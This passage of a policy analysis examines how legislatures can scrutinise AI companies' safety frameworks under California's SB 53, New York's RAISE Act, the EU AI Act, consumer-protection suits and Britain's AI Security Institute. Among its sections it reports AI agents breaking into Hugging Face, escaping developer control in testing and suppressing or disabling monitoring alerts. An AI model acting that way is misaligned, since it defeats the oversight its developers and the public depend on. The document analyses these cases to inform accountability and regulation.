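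Audit offices give legislatures the clearest help because they can check whether the figures are true. Both the MPs and the clerks in Talbot and Johnson's survey wanted the National Audit Office to assess the agreements every year. One clerk thought this would let committees look further wherever there was cause for concern, combining routine checks with inquiries prompted by a warning. The Select Committee on Public Administration's *Fourth Report* thanks the audit office for background briefings and the loan of staff.

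The timing of reports seems to matter as well. The OECD recommends that governments put performance information in the budget document itself, so that legislators see results when they decide on funding. It commends the House of Commons Scrutiny Unit, whose specialists brief committees on spending and results before the committees question ministers. After criticism from GAO, OMB told agencies to brief the relevant committees on the ratings before sending those committees their budget requests.

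There is less direct evidence that legislators pay more attention when there are fewer measures. According to FEDweek's *GAO: More Performance Measures Do Not Translate to Greater Use*, federal agencies produced more measures after 1997, but even their own managers did not report using them significantly more in decisions. OMB made more than 1,700 recommendations and declined to rank them. The Northern Ireland Assembly Research and Information Service's *OBA* proposes giving committees a short report card that shows how much an agency did, how well it did it, and whether anyone is better off. The research service warned that the last question is hard to answer. If a job scheme finds work for 30 people, some of them would probably have found it anyway.

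### From public agencies to AI companies

AI companies, like the English hospitals, supply the data by which others judge them. A company can define what counts as a harmful request, much as an ambulance service could define what counted as a life-threatening call. Outsiders have as much reason to expect gaming from AI companies as from these services, and perhaps more, because the companies also choose their own targets.

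However, a hospital manager could lose a job over a missed target, while no outsider can dismiss an AI executive for missing one. An AI company can also set targets that it expects to meet. It therefore has less need to falsify results, but its targets may also change its behaviour less, as happened with the ambulance target before the star ratings. Customers and investors may put some pressure on companies, mainly by rewarding those that look safe.

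Public agencies could not withhold their data as a trade secret. Auditors examined the hospitals' records and found the altered waiting lists, and patient surveys provided a second measure of the waits. OMB kept American agencies' annual plans confidential, but only until the president sent the budget to Congress. An AI company can withhold its test results indefinitely unless a law or subpoena forces it to release them, and researchers have no group like the patients to survey instead.

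Legislators might read AI companies' reports more carefully than they read those from government agencies, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and a dangerous model attracts more press than one of a department's many targets. But the companies' reports are long and technical, and committees that lacked the staff to check figures on schools will find figures on cyberattacks even harder to check.

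A legislature would also lose more by ignoring an AI company's report than by ignoring a government agency's. Congress could ignore the programme ratings for years without giving up much of its power, because its committees still voted on agencies' budgets and heard from officials and constituents. A committee has no vote on an AI company's budget, and the company's report may be the only regular information it gets.

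Elected governments could also change the targets. The four-hour target for emergency departments rose to 98% of patients by 2005. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care; a review study* recounts that a new coalition government cut it to 95% after the 2010 election, and that it became one of several indicators in 2011. Patients who thought 95% was too low could blame ministers and vote against them. When an AI company lowers a target, its board approves the change, and most of the people exposed to the extra risk have no vote there.

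## Laws that bind companies to their own frameworks and inform legislators

A company can ignore or lower a purely voluntary safety target. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) penalises a large developer that ignores its own framework but leaves the developer mostly free to weaken it. New York has passed a similar law and the European Union a stricter one, and American officials have begun to apply much older consumer-protection laws to companies' safety claims. Under all these laws, officials learn a good deal about the companies, much more than legislators do.

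### Making a company's own promise enforceable

California's SB 53 lists the subjects a safety framework must cover and lets the company decide what to promise about each. Once the company publishes its framework, it is legally bound to keep those promises, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. A violation can bring a civil penalty but not a criminal charge.

This spares lawmakers from writing technical rules about matters such as which biology tests a model should take. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that when AI changes so quickly, early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while delay may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies ways to check. Contributors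 to the report have since gone to work for Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives companies' reports under SB 53, so they are not entirely outside observers, though they also think the state needs to do more.

The weakness of this approach is that a company can limit its legal obligations by promising less. A developer that promises to run six named tests before every release and runs only five has broken the law, but it probably would not have if it had promised "appropriate testing" and run only two. Vague promises are therefore legally safer, and SB 53 gives companies little reason to remove the vague phrases that Stelling and colleagues found in their frameworks.

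A company can also keep its legally binding framework separate from its better-known safety policy. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A legislator who wants to know what Anthropic must do in California has to read the Frontier Compliance Framework.

Unlike Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, SB 53 gives no official the power to send a weak framework back to the company. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI itself decided what its framework meant. If the attorney general took such a dispute to court under SB 53, a judge would decide, and OpenAI's reading would be one side's argument.

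### Whom SB 53 covers and what they must publish

The law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires only large frontier developers to write a safety framework. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later training that modifies the model. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

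The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The requirement to describe an approach is loose, since a company that rarely used outside assessors could perhaps comply by saying so.

The law also covers only catastrophic risk, so the framework can leave out smaller dangers. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's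 control.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card, as OpenAI and Anthropic did before the law. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

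These reports cover only models that a company makes available to others. For models it uses internally, a large developer sends a summary of its risk assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change or the justification, and the law sets no minimum standard for the new version. But outsiders now get a dated reason for every material change, which voluntary frameworks did not always provide.

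### Incidents, penalties and employees

A developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

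The developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

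The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but the defence covers only statements. A company that honestly misread its framework might therefore avoid a penalty for saying it had complied, yet still face one for failing to comply.

A developer may not punish employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Nor may it use contracts to prevent such disclosures. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers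 must also provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints, give the person who complained monthly updates, and share the complaints with directors and officers every quarter.

The list of people to whom these employees may speak does not include legislators or journalists. California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who gives information about a suspected violation of law to a public body holding a hearing or inquiry. An employee who thinks the company's framework is legal but much too weak has less protection when speaking to a committee.

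### What reaches the California Legislature

Three public bodies must report to the Legislature every year. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services reports on critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general reports on disclosures from employees. By the same date, the Department of Technology must send its first recommendations on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. By mid-November 2026, the law had been in force for most of a year, but no reports had been produced because none were due yet.

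The reports on incidents and employees will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and must exclude anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the first report recorded six incidents, a committee could not tell whether six companies had one each or one company had all six, and these would call for different responses. If the next report recorded three, the committee would not know whether the company with the most incidents had improved or had stopped noticing them.

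There are decent reasons for the secrecy. A description of a security hole may help someone use it, and a company may report more frankly if its report won't lead to a public hearing. But only a few companies are large enough to be covered, so anonymity removes most of what a committee would want to know.

The attorney general or the emergency office may also choose to send individual incident reports and employee disclosures to the Legislature, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use, which go to the emergency office. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 therefore gives the Legislature no way to obtain the only regular information about models that companies have not released.

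The Legislature gains officials it can question. It can call the head of the emergency office to explain how many reports arrived, how long staff took to read them, and what staff did next. This partly restores the usual chain of accountability, in which an agency sits between the company and elected members.

### The attack that SB 53 missed

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thought this gap was a mistake. He was also behind a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed before signing SB 53.

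The definitions explain the gap. Nobody died, and no one reported damage near $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest, but it applies only if the models deceived OpenAI itself and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A later discovery may fit better. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether this meets the definition depends on whether the agents used deception and how dangerous the result was.

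In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential data. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a second request, for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI was already extending its own monitoring, so the change would probably have cost it little extra while making its competitors pay for the same precautions. The amendment would still fix one of the most obvious holes in the law and put a specific duty in the statute instead of leaving it to each company's framework.

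No penalty under SB 53 had become public by mid-November. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but the title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act was originally rather different from SB 53, but the amendments brought it close. Both laws now have the same definition of catastrophic risk and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports. The RAISE Act therefore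 shares SB 53's weakness, which is that a company can promise less.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in speed and supervision. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, as the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. But the two laws define an incident in much the same way, so the Hugging Face attack might have fallen outside New York's law too, in which case the shorter deadline would not have applied.

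Under New York's RAISE Act, companies report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The original bill would have sent their reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. The office can write regulations, so it can add detail without waiting for a new law, a power that officials in California mostly lack. It shares enforcement with the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

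Companies don't send any of these documents directly to legislators. The new office must publish an annual report on AI safety, starting in 2028 according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia entry on the law. State legislators can read the report when the public does, and they can also question the superintendent of financial services, who oversees the office. New York will have had the law for at least a year before the first report appears, a slower timetable than California's.

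Illinois has since enacted a third state law on these subjects, which adds a requirement for outside audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union starts from duties set by law, not by companies. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

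A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties. A company that signs the code writes a safety framework, much as it would in California, and sends it to the AI Office, along with a report on each model it puts on the market. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

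A vague framework is less useful to a company under the EU AI Act, because the company must reduce systemic risk whatever it wrote. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require changes and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. Leaving exchange rates aside, California would have to prove about 600 separate violations at the maximum penalty to reach the same sum. The Act gave the Commission these powers over general-purpose models only from August 2026, so there is little experience of how it will use them.

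The code also gives a company two days to make its first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The cybersecurity category seems to fit an incident like the Hugging Face attack better than SB 53 does, but the Act applies to models on the European market, and one of the two models involved was unreleased.

Companies send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office under confidentiality rules, not to members of the European Parliament. The code requires companies to publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission must report periodically on how the law is working to the Parliament and to the Council, where national ministers sit. As adopted, the Act requires the first full report by August 2029 and another every four years after that. It doesn't require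 the Commission to pass on each company's incidents or even a yearly total. Members can question the Commission between reports, but they need to know enough to ask the right questions.

The European law gives officials more power over a company than California's does, but members of the European Parliament will probably receive less regular information about incidents than California's legislators.

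### When a safety claim becomes a deceptive statement

Consumer-protection law can apply to a safety promise even without an AI statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces this law nationally, has a long-standing test for deception. A company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important enough to affect the customer's choice.

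Suppose a company writes that it tests every model in an isolated environment under constant monitoring, and a business pays for a model partly because of that assurance. If it later emerges that nobody monitored the tests at weekends, the FTC could treat the assurance as deceptive, even if it appeared in a blog post and the company had never published a framework. If the company had written only that it cared deeply about safety, the FTC would have almost nothing to disprove. Consumer law therefore also gives companies a reason to be vague, though a company that wants to win cautious customers has to tell them something specific.

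In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency also asked for marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives. The marketing materials are relevant because a deception case compares what a company told customers with what it did.

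The FTC can compel testimony before its own staff, but Congress summons its own witnesses, so CBS News seems to have been mistaken when it added that the FTC could compel the companies to testify before Congress. The inquiry may still help legislators, because a committee could get documents through the FTC that it had never demanded from the company. FTC investigations are normally confidential, but federal law doesn't let the agency withhold the material from a congressional committee that asks for it. The agency has to notify the company only if the material is confidential.

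It is uncertain how aggressively the FTC will act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's new AI task force, which, in Engadget's view, was aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulation. The agency also usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can fine the company if it breaks that order.

States have similar laws and have moved faster. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over deceptive practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. Eight states filed another suit in October. These cases are mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users, including children, while California's November suit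 concerns how a company develops and tests its models.

Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had escaped. The complaint also accuses the company of violating its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had been open about the incident and would keep working with Bonta's office.

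According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation it proves, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders to change the company's practices, which could matter more than the money. Bonta is also suing one of the state's most valuable companies. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus.

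California's deception claim can't be used against a company that is honest about taking large risks, but its public nuisance claim can. The state argues that the potential harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. To decide that, a judge would have to consider how much risk a company may impose on others, which is very close to the political question SB 53 left to the companies.

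Legislators learned from the complaint that OpenAI had admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the company's own count, and most of the cases may have been minor. Legislators might never have learned of them through SB 53, because the emergency office's annual report would leave out any that didn't meet the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, even from its anonymous totals.

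The complaint also shows how far a company can resist an official with legal powers. Bonta served an investigative subpoena around the start of October. By his account, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI maintains that it has cooperated. If the attorney general has trouble getting these details, a committee that relies on his annual summary will not have them either.

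### Federal attempts to override state law

Federal law can override any of the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets the state's emergency office accept a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute if that rule is at least roughly as strict. SB 53 in turn overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

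In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November supporters tried to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill, and a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the provision out. In December President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

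An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct the Justice Department to challenge one in court and put pressure on states through federal funding. Trump's order set out to do both. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues were advising California on how to carry it out. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Attorney General's office counted three federal attempts to prevent state regulation and promised to keep defending the state's laws. Bonta and other attorneys general had written to Congress again in September, this time asking it to regulate the largest AI models and their developers.

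Companies reasonably complain that they must meet different deadlines in different states for reporting the same incident. One national law could fix that and also cover incidents that the states missed. But if Congress removed the state duties without replacing them, California's legislators would lose their annual reports, and members of Congress would get nothing in exchange.

### The laws compared

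| Law | Company's main duty | Recipient | What legislators see | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow its own framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | Annual anonymised totals from 2027; individual reports only if officials choose to send them | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
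| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow its own framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's annual public report from 2028 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risk; report serious incidents; signatories also submit a framework and model reports | The AI Office | Periodic Commission reports on how the law is working | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
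| US federal consumer-protection law | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | The Federal Trade Commission, on demand | Public cases and orders; investigation files if a congressional committee asks | Usually an order first, with fines for breaking it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Avoid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices | The attorney general, by subpoena | Public court filings | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders |

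## Independent testers, auditors, legislative staff and whistleblowers

A legislator who uses these laws to find out whether a model is safe still starts from documents the company wrote. Even if the company wrote them honestly, they may not show whether the model is safe.

Suppose a company reports that its testers tried 200 times to get weapon instructions out of a model and failed every time. If 1.5% of such attempts succeed on average, the testers would still see 200 failures in a row about one time in twenty. The result therefore can't rule out about 1,500 successes in 100,000 real attempts. The testers' skill also matters, because 200 failed attempts by specialists in getting past safeguards are much stronger evidence than 200 by beginners. A legislator reading a summary can't easily tell whether the safeguard was strong or the attempts were weak.

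A company can also report only what it has noticed, as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons filters showed.

Legislators therefore need information from outside the companies' reports, which they can get from government testers, auditors, their own expert staff, and people who have worked at the companies. How much each can help depends on who appoints and pays them, what they are allowed to see, whom they report to, and whether the legislature can make them answer its questions.

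### Britain's government testers

"Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," said Rishi Sunak, who created the AI Security Institute (AISI) as prime minister, in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He called checking their work a job for democratic institutions. AISI, which is part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It works for ministers, and Parliament hears from it mostly through them. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, promised to keep both Houses informed of its work.

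Taxpayers fund the institute, so it doesn't depend on the companies for income. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, many of whom took a pay cut to join. Some came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is hard to avoid because few people know how to test these models.

Publicly funded bodies can still have conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, remained chair of ARIA, a public research funder, when he took a lobbying role at Anthropic. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) called this a clear conflict and asked the AI minister how he would stop commercially valuable information from leaking. ARIA doesn't test models for AISI, but a legislature that relies on public experts needs to ask the same question about them.

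AISI's weakness is that it can access a model before release only if the developer agrees. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that MPs were already complaining about this in 2024. Some developers had not given the institute their models despite an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit the year before, and a committee wanted the next government to name those developers and publish their reasons.

When companies cooperate, the public can learn a good deal quickly. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, AISI was the only body outside the US that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of its Claude Mythos model. Within a week, the institute published a warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure, so members of Parliament could read about the risk without asking permission.

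But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. Ruberry (2026) also reported the refusal in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, and IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described it as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

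The companies may not make the final decision on access either. Later in September, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't list them all. He also admitted, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

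### What an AISI test means

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the House of Commons business committee on 13 October 2026 that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models, according to Infobae. He acknowledged that it could not stop a company from releasing a model the institute considered dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for now.

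If a company tells a committee that AISI tested its model, the committee knows only that the test took place. It has to ask what the testers found, how long they had, which safeguards the company switched off for them, and what the company changed afterwards. A company can start selling a model after AISI has found serious problems with it and still truthfully say that AISI tested it.

Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told the same committee that they would act on a credible warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Anthropic promised to withdraw a model if any of these bodies presented convincing evidence of danger. OpenAI's representative said the company could halt training or deployment of a model it controlled. Both men pointed out that other firms sometimes host their models. These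 are also commitments the companies set for themselves, and the company decides whether the evidence is convincing.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights notes in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to prevent a release, and that AISI has no statutory power. The business committee has since recommended a separate regulator with such powers.

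Parliament has had trouble getting a meeting with AISI itself. In July 2026 the business committee asked to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), complained on 7 September in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months, and that the institute had then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. He told de Zoete that this was not how Parliament expected public institutions to behave. The pressure worked, and de Zoete appeared five weeks later, but the delay came from a public body whose minister sits in Parliament.

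### The letter that Burnham read to MPs

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read the Liaison Committee parts of a letter from AISI that he had received over the weekend.

AISI wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. It called how far this would go "highly uncertain", including whether AI could come to build more capable AI without human involvement. According to the passage in Nation.Cymru's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the institute concluded that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it again stressed that this was highly uncertain.

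The institute was firmer about safeguards, though it did not claim that they will fail. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its advice to the prime minister that current techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems. This matters for safety frameworks because companies tend to promise safeguards for future models without specifying them.

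UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that signs that AI has begun to improve itself may appear only once the process is under way. If so, a legislature that waits for clear evidence before acting may get it too late. The article also reports that several authorities and AI companies have warned that the technology may already be crossing safety thresholds.

AISI bases some of its concern on measurements of how long a hacking task AI can complete by itself. The institute had found that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it put the doubling time at under five months, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Doubling every eight months almost triples the length in a year, while doubling every five months increases it more than fivefold. But these results are for hacking, and the institute's experts are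 making a judgment when they go from them to losing control of AI research.

The passages Burnham read are about the industry as a whole. A committee could use them to argue for a law, but they would not help it decide whether one company had kept a particular promise.

MPs also heard the letter because Burnham wanted them to. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that he asked AISI to publish it that afternoon, which let members compare the parts he had selected with the full text. Ministers could have kept the letter private. No rule requires the institute to warn Parliament when it warns the prime minister. Adding one, with an exception for material that would help an attacker, would be a fairly easy reform.

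### The American counterpart

The US centre for testing AI models is part of the Department of Commerce. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). WSOC-TV reports that it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's.

Its budget has stayed at that level for three years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in the summer of 2026. Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million and proposed that figure in an amendment, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what the work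 would cost. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed the centre needed more money, since the people who can test these models earn far more in industry.

In the Senate, a bipartisan group introduced its own bill in February. One of the bill's sponsors, Maria Cantwell, spoke of voluntary standards and new assessment tools in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Putting the centre into law would let Congress define the centre's job, make it report regularly, and stop a president from quietly closing it, but would not by itself give it a right to see a company's models.

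### Auditors and the companies that pay them

An auditor checks a company's claims against its records and practices. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers, unlike California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Audits give legislators different information depending on what the auditor checks. An audit like the outside review of Anthropic's procedures would show whether a company ran the tests it promised, but not whether those tests were too easy.

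California legislators have considered two bills about who may do this work. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage, and the certifying bodies would have reported to the Legislature every year. The legal protection would have given developers a strong reason to submit to outside checks, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The quality of the checks would therefore have depended a good deal on the attorney general's willingness to remove bad certifiers.

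AB 1405, a more modest bill from the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by them. A register would give a committee a list of auditors and a place to look for complaints about them, but it wouldn't ensure that their audits were good.

The usual worry about auditors is that the audited company pays them. An auditor that finds too many faults may lose the client, and one that also sells the client advice has more to lose. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some of their readings rechecked. Later they also paid auditors more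 for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered. It also dealt with pollution, which a second inspector can measure, whereas two honest experts may disagree about whether a model could help build a weapon. But the result supports the best reply to the worry, which is that a company can pay for an audit as long as someone else chooses the auditor. American nuclear regulation works roughly this way. Plants pay fees that cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, but the commission chooses the inspectors stationed at a plant and moves them on after some years.

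Fees can still affect a regulator's attitude, as the FDA's experience with drug companies suggests. A legislature would need to set the fee by law, so that a company could not threaten to withhold it.

The auditor's report also has to reach someone outside the company who can act on it, which the White House accord does not require.

### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers allow closer checking by embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, ANI reported.

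An evaluator who receives a finished model shortly before launch can test what it does, but has little chance to see how the company trained it or how staff used it before then. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI during the attack on Hugging Face might have noticed that nobody was watching the agents properly. An embedded evaluator could also compare the company's published account with the discussions that led to it.

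Evaluators who share an office with developers for a year may start to see problems as the developers do, and they may hope for a job at the company. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, as it does with inspectors at nuclear plants.

The two pledges are also voluntary, so each company can choose whom to admit and can end the arrangement. Unless companies also promise not to interfere with evaluators' reports, a committee may hear from embedded evaluators only what the company has approved. None of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included that promise. From evidence it received in 2026, the business committee found that independent evaluators still lack guaranteed access, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

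Mint's article suggested that the companies turn to AISI, which has no commercial stake in the result. That would settle who pays and give Parliament a minister to question about the evaluators' work. But AISI's staff are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements, so they could not speak freely to a committee either.

### Experts who work for the legislature

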